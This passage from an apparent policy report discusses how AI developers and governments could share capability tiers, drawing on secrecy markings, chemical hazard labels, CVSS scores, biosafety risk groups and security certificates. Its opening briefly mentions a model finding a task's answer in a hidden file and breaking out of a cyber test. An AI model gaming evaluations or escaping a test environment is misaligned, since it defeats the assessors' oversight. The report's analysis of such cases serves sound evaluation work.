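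The right rule probably depends on what the tier is for. A model that finds the answer to a coding task in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can write the code, but one that breaks out of a cyber test to get the answer may have shown the ability the assessor is worried about, even if it failed the task as set. Under a shared rule, assessors could record such cases separately and send them to a person to judge.

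### Two honest assessors

Chance would divide assessors even if they agreed on everything else. Suppose a model completes an attack in 5% of runs, and two honest assessors each test it ten times. Their rule is that one success puts the model in the higher tier. Each has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of seeing a success. They disagree if only one of them sees one, and the chance of that is

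*2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48*

The two assessors would put the same model in different tiers about 48% of the time. With fifty runs each, both would usually see a success, and they would disagree about 14% of the time.

More runs don't solve the problem for every model. The next table gives the chance that the two assessors disagree under three rules, assuming the runs are independent.

| Model's true success rate | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 1 in 50 | At least 5 in 50 |
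|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 48% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 48% | 14% | 19% |
| 10% | 45% | 1% | 49% |
| 20% | 19% | Under 1% | 4% |
| 60% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

If one success is enough to put a model in the higher tier, going from ten runs to fifty mostly means that assessors will disagree about weaker models instead. Requiring five successes in fifty means they will disagree about models that succeed about a tenth of the time. Some model will always be close to the threshold, but a model as strong as Mythos Preview, with six completions in ten runs, would be in the higher tier under any of these rules.

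The premise behind waiting is therefore partly right. Assessors who ran the same test in the same way would agree on the clear cases but often disagree on borderline ones. Similarly, software security analysts have for years given the same flaw different severity scores, even when using the same published formula.

Cost is a weak reason to do only ten runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so fifty runs would cost about $4,250. Assessors can also decide how many runs to do as they go. AISI has published optstop, a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Two assessors would need to adopt the same stopping rule in advance, or one could stop when the results suited them.

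To share a tier, then, developers and governments would have to agree on much more than its name:

- which version of the model the assessor tests, and whether it still refuses dangerous requests
- the token budget, and the software through which the model acts
- the number of runs, the number of successes that count, and whether retries are allowed
- how to score cheating and refusals
- which result stands when two assessors disagree

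Two assessors could pool their runs and make a single decision, which would remove the disagreement. If they can't share data, the higher tier could apply until a third assessor has tested the model. This would sometimes keep a safe model in the higher tier for a few weeks, but it would also stop a developer from choosing whichever assessor happened to see no successes.

### Joint tests by national institutes

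National AI safety institutes have already practised testing together. Their international network, founded in November 2024 with ten members, ran a pilot that month on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B to learn how much differences in method would affect the results. The institutes tested the model's general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages.

In the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the design. The participants used the same models and five categories of harm, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers.

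The participants still found two sources of variation. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI judge didn't always agree with the human reviewers. This disagreement matters more for tiers because it comes from the assessor rather than the model. They recommended clearer instructions for human reviewers, more careful checks on the AI judge, and translations that suit the local culture.

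The third exercise dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the participants used tasks from public benchmarks and mainly studied methodological problems rather than the models' capabilities.

The three exercises show that institutes from Kenya to Japan can run a common test. But none of the exercises put a model in a tier, so they don't show how often national institutes would agree on one. The reports on the second and third exercises list nine participants. The United States, whose assessors would matter most for any shared scale, is not among them.

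### Biology in a real laboratory

In biology, assessors have an additional problem, because a model's test scores can differ greatly from what people manage to do with its help. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the best experiment on this so far and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, they worked on laboratory tasks that together resembled rebuilding a virus from its genetic material.

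About four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core of the process, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it. Models at the time already did very well on written biology tests, so an assessor who relied on those tests would have expected a much larger benefit.

The models may still have helped people in the trial. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the group without AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

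An assessor who acts only on proof of danger and one who requires proof of safety would put these models in different tiers, because the range includes both no benefit and a doubling. A larger trial would narrow the range, but a study like this takes months, and developers have released much stronger models since it ended.

### Tiers are already in use

Developers and governments would still have to make these decisions while they waited. The three developers that strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues reported, had to act on imperfect tests, and OpenAI and the American government already have their own cyber thresholds. Without shared tiers, each developer or government will keep using the tests it prefers, and outsiders will find it harder to notice bad tests.

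Common testing also exposed many of the faults described here. AISI had rival companies' models attack the same network and published the number of runs and the token budgets, so others could see how few runs some of the results were based on. Researchers have begun to build alternatives, such as *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which offers several simulated networks that anyone can use. In its tests, models' results were unstable across repeated runs. AISI is working on networks with active defenders, which would show whether a model can successfully attack a company that is defending itself.

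The worry about locking in a bad measure is a good reason to keep the test separate from the wording of the tier, so that technical staff can replace the test. Governments could also agree that a test expires once leading models pass it nearly every time. Under that rule, the older cyber benchmarks would have expired before they made two rather different models look the same.

Supporters of waiting also need to say what they are waiting for. One reasonable condition would be that two institutes separately test the same ten models and agree on the tier of at least nine. The institutes could start by testing a single model on AISI's network. If each did fifty runs at $85 a run, the computing would cost about $8,500 in total.

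## How states and agencies match their secrecy markings

Even if two institutes always got the same test results, someone would still have to decide whether anyone else must accept their verdict. Governments have long faced this problem with secret documents. Inside one country, a small group of officials decides what is secret. Allies exchange secrets every day even though no one has that power over several countries.

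### Who decides in the United States

President Obama set the current American rules in *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, still described it as the governing order in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (August 2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) did too. The National Security Council began a review in 2022, but the review produced no new policy in 2024.

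The order has three levels. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official who chooses the level must be able to identify or describe the damage.

*Original classification* is the first decision that something is secret. Only the US president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials with a written delegation can make it. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) a total of 1,661 delegations. The official also gives a reason and sets a date or event that ends the secrecy, usually within 10 years and, for nearly all information, within 25.

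Everyone else does *derivative classification*. A person who quotes or summarises a Secret document copies its marking onto the new document, or looks up the subject in a classification guide, which lists kinds of information and their levels. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the last published totals, from 2017, were 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, a ratio of about 840 to one. ISOO then stopped publishing government-wide totals because the agencies' data were too poor.

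An AI scale could copy this division of labour. A few assessors would assign tiers to the main models, and developers would give a smaller or retrained version the tier of the model it came from. The inherited tier could only be provisional, because further training can give a model abilities that the original lacked, and shrinking a model can remove some. A summary, by contrast, rarely contains more secrets than the document it summarises.

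The order also requires officials to use the lower level in doubtful cases. OpenAI did the opposite when, as a precaution, it treated Astra as High in biology. Each choice makes sense in its setting. Officials are tempted to mark too much as secret because nobody blames them for caution, whereas a developer loses customers by placing its own model too high.

### Errors and appeals

A single written standard has not made officials consistent. ISOO checked 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal year 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, which doesn't mean the classification level was wrong. Eight of the nine classification guides ISOO examined had some defect. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader. At another agency, the guide met the rules, but none of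 the employees ISOO interviewed used it or knew it existed.

Agencies also disagree about the same document. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the State Department will often approve a document for release that the CIA then insists on keeping secret. Officials can disagree about the same text because the standard, "damage to the national security", leaves so much to judgement. AI assessors disagree partly because test results vary by chance, but thresholds that refer to "severe harm" also leave much to judgement.

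People cleared to hold a document can challenge its level. The order requires agencies to protect them from retaliation and to have an impartial official or panel review the challenge. If the agency rejects the challenge, they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which has members from six parts of the government. In fiscal year 2024, the panel decided one such appeal, from someone at the NSA. The panel upheld the NSA's decision but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret.

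The same panel hears appeals from members of the public who want old documents declassified. It decided 14 of these in the year and closed another 44 without a ruling, while about 1,200 were waiting. At that rate it would need about 20 years to clear the queue, even with no new appeals. The 14 cases covered 33 documents, and the panel released 26 of them in full or in part. People choose which refusals to appeal, so this isn't a fair sample of all secrets, but it suggests that outside review is worth having.

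A developer couldn't wait 20 years, or even one, to contest a tier, because its model would be obsolete by then. The order's rule for contractors and licensees is a better precedent. If they produce information that seems to need classifying but lack the authority to classify it, they protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

### Nuclear secrets and private research

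The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The NSA can therefore classify its own benchmark for AI models and its own test results. It can't use the order to classify a private company's model or research simply because they are dangerous.

Nuclear information has a separate category, *Restricted Data*, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept when it rewrote the law in 1954. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has removed from the category. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The Department of Energy runs this system and grants its own clearances.

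The president's order can't override the statute. A nuclear document may be marked both "Restricted Data" and with one of the three ordinary levels, and a Top Secret clearance from another department doesn't by itself let someone read it. The Departments of Energy and Defense can jointly move information about the military use of weapons into a third category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. So even the country with the clearest classifying authority classifies information under more than one authority.

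Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research done outside government. They also describe how, around 1940, before the government took charge, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard agreed among themselves to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. One unpublished paper indicated that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it in favor of heavy water, but they never got enough heavy water for their key experiments.

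Szilard's group had no legal power over anyone. Its restraint worked because few people could produce the results and they agreed on who the enemy was. Today's leading developers are also few, but they compete for customers, and their researchers move between companies and publish in the same fields as thousands of outsiders.

A law would apply to people who refuse to cooperate, but American courts might not uphold it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Courts have barely tested the nuclear secrecy law against this standard. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere,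 so no higher court ruled on whether information can be born secret.

The nuclear category is also easier to apply than one for AI would be. An official can tell from reading a paper that it concerns warhead design, but can't tell from a description of a model whether the model can break into a hardened network. A method that improves a model's hacking may improve its ordinary programming just as much, so a category wide enough to cover the dangerous research would also cover a great deal of useful work.

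### Equivalence tables between allies

In 1950 the United States added a fourth level, Top Secret, which aligned its scale with those of its allies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. Three years later it dropped its lowest level, Restricted. NATO kept four levels, and the two scales have not matched completely since.

| NATO | United States | Germany | Britain until 2014 | Britain since 2014 |
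|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Top Secret | Top Secret | Streng geheim | Top Secret | Top Secret |
| NATO Secret | Secret | Geheim | Secret | Secret |
| NATO Confidential | Confidential | VS-Vertraulich | Confidential | No equivalent |
| NATO Restricted | No equivalent | VS-Nur für den Dienstgebrauch | Restricted | Official-Sensitive, a marking within Official |

Pairs of countries write tables like this into security agreements. When a German document marked "Geheim" arrives in Washington, the recipient looks up the American equivalent, Secret, and protects the document at least as well as an American one at that level. The document can keep its German marking. Germany remains the *originator*, and under these agreements only the originator can lower the level or allow a third country to see the contents.

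The United States has no Restricted level, but it can honour a foreign Restricted marking. Executive Order 13526 requires protection at least equivalent to what the foreign government demands. If lighter rules than those for Confidential meet that requirement, agencies may use them, and may show the document to people without a clearance who need to know its contents. NATO also uses an extra marking, Atomal, to separate the nuclear information that the United States and Britain share with the alliance.

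States can match their markings without a common classifying authority. NATO's security office inspects how members protect the alliance's information, but it doesn't decide which American or German documents are secret. Germany accepts an American decision to mark a document Secret without checking whether it would count as "Geheim" under the German definition, which makes the arrangement a form of mutual recognition.

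A government can reasonably trust an ally's secrecy markings because a country that marks its own secrets too low mostly hurts itself. When a developer puts its model in too low a tier, however, much of the harm falls on other people, so a government would be unwise to accept a company's tier as readily as an ally's marking. It might accept a tier from an allied government's institute if that institute had done its own tests.

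The originator's right to control who sees shared material transfers better to AI, at least for evidence such as test results. Britain's AI Security Institute could send the US government the full results of a cyber test and keep the right to decide whether Japan sees them. The developer would probably want a similar right, since the results may reveal how its model works. The originator loses control of the model itself once someone publishes the weights.

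### Britain's change of 2014

On 2 April 2014 Britain replaced six markings (Unclassified, Protect, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) with three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers most of the government's work. Staff can add "Sensitive" to Official material that needs more care, but this doesn't create a fourth level. The government wanted a simpler scheme that would let most civil servants use ordinary commercial technology.

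The new levels also depended on the likely attacker. Protection at Official is meant to keep out most criminals and ordinary hackers, while Secret is for information that needs protection from highly capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services. A document that had been Confidential might therefore become Official or Secret, depending on its contents and who would want it. Departments didn't have to re-mark old files.

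Other countries' Confidential and Restricted levels no longer had British equivalents. Britain rounded Confidential up to Secret, so a document marked "VS-Vertraulich" in Germany gets the protection of a British Secret one. Foreign Restricted material is handled as Official-Sensitive. Rounding up is safe but inconvenient, because fewer people have access to Secret systems. It also makes the original marking important, because if British officials re-marked the German document as Secret and sent it home, Germany might have to treat it as "Geheim", one level above its original marking.

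More countries may end up with this gap. France merged its two lower levels in 2021, and ISOO has recommended that the United States drop Confidential, partly to match the two-tier systems of many close allies. American agencies seem to place little value on separate authority to classify at that level. Only four of the 1,661 delegations of classification authority in fiscal year 2024 were for Confidential alone, although officials with authority over the higher levels can use it too.

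Rounding up would settle some mismatches between AI developers. Google DeepMind's tracked level for biological and chemical weapons has no equivalent at OpenAI, so OpenAI could treat a Google model at that level as High, though this would be strict. Rounding up doesn't work for OpenAI's Critical level in cyber, because Google DeepMind has no higher level to round up to.

The way the United States handles foreign Restricted documents suggests a solution. It gives them the protection the originator requires without changing its own scale. Google and Anthropic could similarly agree to apply a set of duties to any model that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, without adding a level to their own frameworks. The companies would still have to agree on who decides whether a model meets the definition, which isn't an issue with documents because they are already marked.

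### One label for unclassified information

Governments also hold a lot of information that is sensitive but not classified, such as medical records, police files and companies' trade secrets. By 2009 American agencies were using more than 100 labels for it, including "For Official Use Only" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive". The same label could mean different things at two agencies, and staff often couldn't tell whether they were allowed to share a document.

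In November 2010 President Obama ordered the agencies to replace these labels with one programme, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (CUI), run by the National Archives. CUI keeps many separate categories, because they rest on different laws, but puts them under one label with a minimum standard of protection. This makes it close to a common minimum, imposed on agencies that all answer to the same president.

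The detailed rule followed in 2016. ISOO (2019) reviewed progress in fiscal year 2018 and found that many agencies had still not submitted budget estimates for the work. ISOO later set deadlines at the end of 2020 and 2021. Its self-reported agency figures for September 2024 cover 15 cabinet departments and 67 other agencies.

| Requirement | Deadline | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
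| Written policy | End of 2020 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical protection | End of 2021 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Protection of computer systems | End of 2021 | 41% | 54% | 5% |

Almost 14 years after the order, only half the agencies had a finished policy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish its own at the end of 2029, nine years late. The National Archives, which runs the programme, expected to finish in January 2026. ISOO blames the pandemic and the White House review that began in 2022, which made many agencies slow down in case the rules changed.

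Defence contractors have had common rules for handling sensitive data since 2017, but many companies working for civilian agencies are still waiting for them. A rule proposed in June 2026 would make those companies meet a federal security standard and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). On 7 October, Starks (2026) described the rules as close to completion in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*.

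Contractors also have trouble knowing what the label covers. In September 2026, during the CUI programme's sixteenth year, ISOO gave agencies basic instructions to identify the CUI they give to contractors, explain how to recognise CUI that the contractors produce, and provide a way to challenge the label (described in Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (2026)).

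*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the delay. It examines seven American schemes that make companies in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care follow common security standards. The schemes worked less well when leadership, requirements, checks or enforcement was weak. CUI has had written requirements for years, but ISOO relies heavily on agencies' own reports and can't fine agencies that are late. Checks on contractors also weakened in July 2026, when the Department of War suspended its requirement for outside assessments while it reviewed the programme. Contractors still have to protect the information.

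An AI scale wouldn't necessarily take as long. CUI applies to millions of documents in 82 agencies, some of which still use paper, while perhaps ten companies train the most capable models. But unlike the agencies, those companies don't answer to one president, and Mitch and colleagues expect weaker compliance with an industry-led certification scheme than with mandatory standards. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would run an industry-led scheme, so a deadline alone is unlikely to be enough.

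### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams use a much simpler labelling system, the *Traffic Light Protocol* (TLP), which spread without a law requiring it. The sender of a warning, for example about a new flaw in banking software, chooses a colour to show how far the recipient may pass it on.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
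| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A British government centre for protecting infrastructure devised the Traffic Light Protocol in the early 2000s, and other groups then adapted it. Their versions differed in small but important ways, such as whether a company could pass an Amber warning to its customers. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to cyber incidents, worked with the main users on a single definition and published it in 2016. Its 2022 revision renamed White as Clear and added Amber+Strict, so senders could use separate labels to allow or forbid sharing with customers.

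The protocol spread partly because it costs almost nothing and a team can start using it in an afternoon, without clearances or special computers. It also works between a bank and a government in different countries. No authority punishes someone who forwards a Red message, but the sender may leave that person out of the next warning, which is a serious penalty for a security team that depends on hearing early. Governments use the labels too, and in 2024 the White House told American agencies to respect them as far as the law allows.

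AI developers could already use the protocol to share information about their models. A company that found a jailbreak that worked on its rivals' models could send the details to their security teams as Amber+Strict, and the teams could fix it before customers or attackers heard about it. The companies would not first have to agree on how serious the jailbreak was.

The colours wouldn't help anyone sort the models. OpenAI's public announcement that Astra was Critical would be marked Clear, while a company might mark an embarrassing but harmless test result Red. A developer's tier is also a claim about what its model can do, and can be false, whereas a colour only expresses how widely the sender wants the information shared.

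## How other fields share a scale when no one body classifies

Chemicals, software flaws, dangerous organisms and security products are all rated on scales that cross borders, although for most of what these scales cover, nobody can assign a level that binds everyone. Another laboratory can check the hazard label on a drum of solvent, so the label resembles a capability tier more closely than a secrecy marking does.

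### Chemicals

The United Nations published the *Globally Harmonized System* (GHS) in 2003. It sorts chemical hazards into classes, such as acute toxicity and skin corrosion, and divides most classes into numbered categories, with 1 as the most severe. For poisons taken by mouth, the category depends on the dose that kills half of the test animals. Category 1 goes up to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, category 2 up to 50, category 3 up to 300, category 4 up to 2,000 and category 5 up to 5,000.

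The GHS has no legal force until a country adopts it, and countries can adopt it in *building blocks*. A country may leave out a class or category, but it is supposed to keep the UN thresholds for the rest. The European Union left out several, including category 5 for acute toxicity and the mildest category of skin irritation, according to a comparison by its chemicals agency, ECHA (2025). A substance with a lethal dose of 3,000 milligrams per kilogram therefore has no acute toxicity category in Germany, but is in category 5 in any country that adopted the whole class. Both countries still begin category 4 at the same dose. Similarly, OpenAI could omit a lower level that Google DeepMind uses, as long as neither company moved their shared thresholds.

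Manufacturers and importers classify their own substances. They compare the evidence on each substance with the criteria and report their classification to ECHA, which puts it in a public inventory. By January 2011, ECHA had received about 3.1 million reports on more than 107,000 substances, or about 29 per substance.

Those reports often conflict. When ECHA (2012) opened the inventory to the public, it acknowledged that some companies had classified the same substance differently and that it had not checked the quality of the entries. The European Commission, citing a 2017 study, later reported that almost 60% of companies had multiple classifications on file for a single substance. That figure counts companies, so it doesn't show how many substances have conflicting entries. *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, from DGUV's institute for workplace safety in Germany, gives a rough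 indication, describing numerous different classifications for most substances.

Some of the conflicts are legitimate. One company's product may contain an impurity that another's doesn't, or come as a fine powder that people can inhale. But companies can also interpret the same data or rules differently, as the Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals' *How to notify* (2024) explains, and some lack data. The inventory shows how many companies chose each classification, but usually not why they differ.

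European law requires companies that report the same substance to "make every effort" to agree on an entry, as ECHA (2013) reminded them. ECHA set up an online forum for reaching agreement, and Ireland's regulator encourages companies to use the inventory as common ground, according to HSA's *Notification to the C&L Inventory*. The conflicts the Commission described had persisted despite these efforts. During the Commission's consultation on reform, people asked that ECHA be able to delete incorrect and obsolete entries after informing the company.

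For some substances, the EU sets the classification itself. A national authority, or in some cases a company, proposes a *harmonised classification*. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee, made up of scientific experts, gives an opinion, and the Commission adds the resulting classification to an annex of the law. Every supplier must use that classification for the hazards it covers and classify the substance's other hazards itself. The annex covers a few thousand substances and focuses on serious hazards such as cancer and infertility.

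The EU has a practical reason to want a single classification for each of these substances, because its laws on pesticides and biocides rely on harmonised classifications. It would make little sense to ban one company's weedkiller and allow the same weedkiller from another because the companies had interpreted a cancer study differently.

The binding list doesn't ensure that sellers obey the rules. The Commission reports widespread violations in online sales, especially by sellers outside the EU, and cites an inspection in which 75% of 2,752 products broke the regulation. Many of those violations may have concerned labels and advertisements, but inspectors would have the same difficulty enforcing a binding AI tier against a foreign company.

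### Software flaws

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and two lower levels cover the remaining scores above zero. An advisory council to the American government developed CVSS, and FIRST, the association that defines the Traffic Light Protocol, maintains it.

An assessor answers eight questions under version 3.1. Four ask how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether the attack needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. Three ask how badly the attack would harm the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data or services. The last, called scope, asks whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component. Each answer to the first seven has a fixed number, and if the scope doesn't change, the formula is

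*impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]*

*ease of attack = 8.22 × V × X × P × U*

*score = impact + ease of attack, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10*

*C*, *I* and *A* are the three kinds of harm, *V* is the attacker's position, *X* the special conditions, *P* the account and *U* the victim's involvement. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet without an account or special conditions, and all three harms are high. Each harm counts as 0.56, so the impact is 5.87. If no victim has to do anything, *U* is 0.85, the ease of attack is 3.89 and the score is 9.8. If a victim has to click on a link, *U* is 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8, which moves the flaw from Critical to High. If the assessor also decides that the scope changes, a slightly different formula raises the score to 9.6.

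Experienced CVSS users disagree about these answers. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who score flaws at work. One flaw let an attacker store malicious code on a website, where it would run for every visitor. FIRST's examples count the visit as an action by the victim, but only 58% of respondents did. Respondents also split about 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws where the researchers examined it.

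Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed. Much of the disagreement between assessors may therefore come from the questions, since many people did not answer them consistently. Years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

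Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that experts said cause arguments, so their results probably exaggerate everyday disagreement. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, used ordinary records instead. By mid-2025, 458 organisations in 40 countries had authority to register flaws, and many of them, such as Microsoft, score flaws in their own products. The American government's National Vulnerability Database also publishes scores. About 44,000 flaws had scores from both the database and another organisation, and the two scores differed for 61% of them.

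That figure is probably too high as well, because the database may not add its own score when it would match the organisation's. When Zhang and colleagues counted every missing database score as agreement, 48% of organisations typically gave at least one answer that differed from the database's. After January 2025, the share fell to 16%. Organisations had begun to write fuller descriptions of flaws, which probably helped. But the share would also fall under this method if the database scored fewer flaws.

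The study is less clear on whether companies play down their own flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when software makers disagree with the database, they rate flaws about 1.2 points higher. But that figure is relative to the baseline in their statistical model, which is about 1.5 points below the database. Adding the two figures puts a typical maker's score slightly below the database's. Neither reading suggests that makers greatly understate severity on average.

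Some disagreements are justified because a flaw can be less serious in one company's version of a product. For example, a company may ship Linux with a protection switched on that makes the flaw harder to exploit. Other disagreements don't change the severity level. For a 2019 flaw in runC, a tool that runs isolated programs, Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of four organisations with those of two analysts who had carried out the attack. They disagreed about the attack's difficulty and the privileges an attacker needs, but the formula gives scores from 7.5 to 8.6 for their answers, all of which are rated High.

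Nobody decides which score is right. FIRST can improve the questions, and it dropped the scope question in version 4, but it doesn't rule on individual flaws. Zhang and colleagues advise organisations that combine scores from several sources to choose in advance which source takes precedence. A hospital can do that without asking anyone, because it only has to decide which of its own computers to patch first.

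### Dangerous organisms

Biology has two scales that people often confuse. *Risk groups* classify organisms, from group 1 (unlikely to cause disease) to group 4 (causes severe disease that may spread easily and usually has no treatment). *Biosafety levels*, the model for Anthropic's AI tiers, classify laboratories, from those with ordinary benches at level 1 to those with sealed rooms and protective suits at level 4. The World Health Organization (WHO) published criteria for the risk groups but never assigned organisms to them, so national authorities made their own lists.

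*Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) compares the lists of the US National Institutes of Health, the EU and China. China numbers its groups in the opposite order, with 1 as the most dangerous, so the paper's table converts them to match the others. Some entries may have changed since 2014.

| Organism | NIH | EU | China, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
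| Ebola virus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rabies virus | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Yellow fever virus | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Kyasanur Forest disease virus | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Eastern equine encephalitis virus | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Most NIH and EU grades match. Of the 43 organisms in the comparison that have both, eight are in different groups, never more than one group apart. Another five differ only for some strains. The eastern equine encephalitis virus is in a different group on each of the three lists.

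Authorities classify organisms differently partly because each adapted the wording of the definitions. Under the WHO's criteria, a group 3 organism does not ordinarily spread from person to person, while under the EU's it may spread in the community. Local conditions also differ. China's top group includes organisms that nobody has found in the country, which makes sense because an escape could introduce a new disease. *Strengthening Biosecurity in Iraq* gives the example of foot-and-mouth disease, which the United States treats as a top threat because an outbreak would devastate its cattle industry. In Iraq, the disease is already widespread, and vets and vaccines control it.

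These differences persist because each country's grade mainly governs its own laboratories. A German laboratory follows the European list even if American laboratories may handle the same bacterium with less containment. But an escaped virus could cross a border, so one country's lenient grade can put its neighbours at risk.

The WHO's 2004 manual related the two scales, and many people read the relationship as a fixed rule. *Pathogen Security*, for example, describes a group 3 organism as requiring a level 3 laboratory. The WHO called this a misconception in the manual's fourth edition, published in 2020. The risk also depends on what people do with the organism and how well trained they are. Examining a sputum smear for tuberculosis is much less dangerous than growing large amounts of the bacterium. High-containment laboratories are expensive to build and run, so a fixed rule could make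 a poor country pay for one to do fairly safe work.

Under the new edition, each laboratory is meant to assess its own work. Core requirements apply to everyone, stronger controls are added where the assessment shows they are needed, and maximum containment is reserved for the most dangerous work. Countries still keep their own lists, and scientists still argue over entries. *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* argues for moving the bacteria that cause scrub typhus, a treatable disease, down to group 2.

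A risk group is like a capability tier, and the kind of work a laboratory does is like a release condition. The WHO's change is a reason not to attach one fixed set of safeguards to each AI tier, because a model may need different protection inside a company than on a public website. But case-by-case assessments are harder for outsiders to compare, because two laboratories that both handle a group 3 organism may now be right to use quite different safeguards.

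### Security certificates

The *Common Criteria* are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes how an evaluation works. The maker lists the security requirements its product meets and gathers evidence. A private laboratory checks the evidence, runs its own tests and looks for weaknesses. A third body oversees the laboratories and keeps them consistent.

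The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. At EAL2 the laboratory works mainly from design descriptions and tests. At EAL4 it also examines source code, and at EAL7 the maker must supply mathematical proofs about the design.

Governments accept one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Cyprus, which joined in August 2025, only accepts them, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* (2025). The original arrangement covered levels up to EAL4, but since September 2014 members have had to recognise certificates only up to EAL2, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. If a German laboratory certifies a product at EAL5, another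 member can treat the certificate as EAL2.

The only other certificates members recognise are those that exactly follow a *collaborative protection profile*. Governments, makers and laboratories write these profiles together, and each sets out the requirements and tests for one kind of product, such as firewalls.

The CCRA Management Committee wanted results that were "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective" (*CCRA Vision Statement*, 2012), and it wanted recognition to rest on a level that everyone could achieve. A more thorough evaluation depends more on the laboratory's skill and judgement, so a foreign government has less reason to assume that its own laboratory would have reached the same verdict. The *Vision Statement* records that two nations objected to the EAL2 limit, although all the nations supported the joint profiles.

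A smaller group of European states went further and accepted one another's certificates at much higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. They had only a few experienced laboratories, which worked on the same kinds of chip and developed shared attack methods. Their experience suggests that mutual recognition can extend to difficult tests if the group is small and the assessors work closely together.

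The available evidence is mostly about how the arrangement works in practice. Few people have measured how often two laboratories would disagree about the same product, since the arrangement exists to avoid testing it twice. In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), 45.9% of survey participants thought there was a lack of mutual recognition between the countries where they sold products. The United States also kept certified products on its list for two years, while other countries kept them for five.

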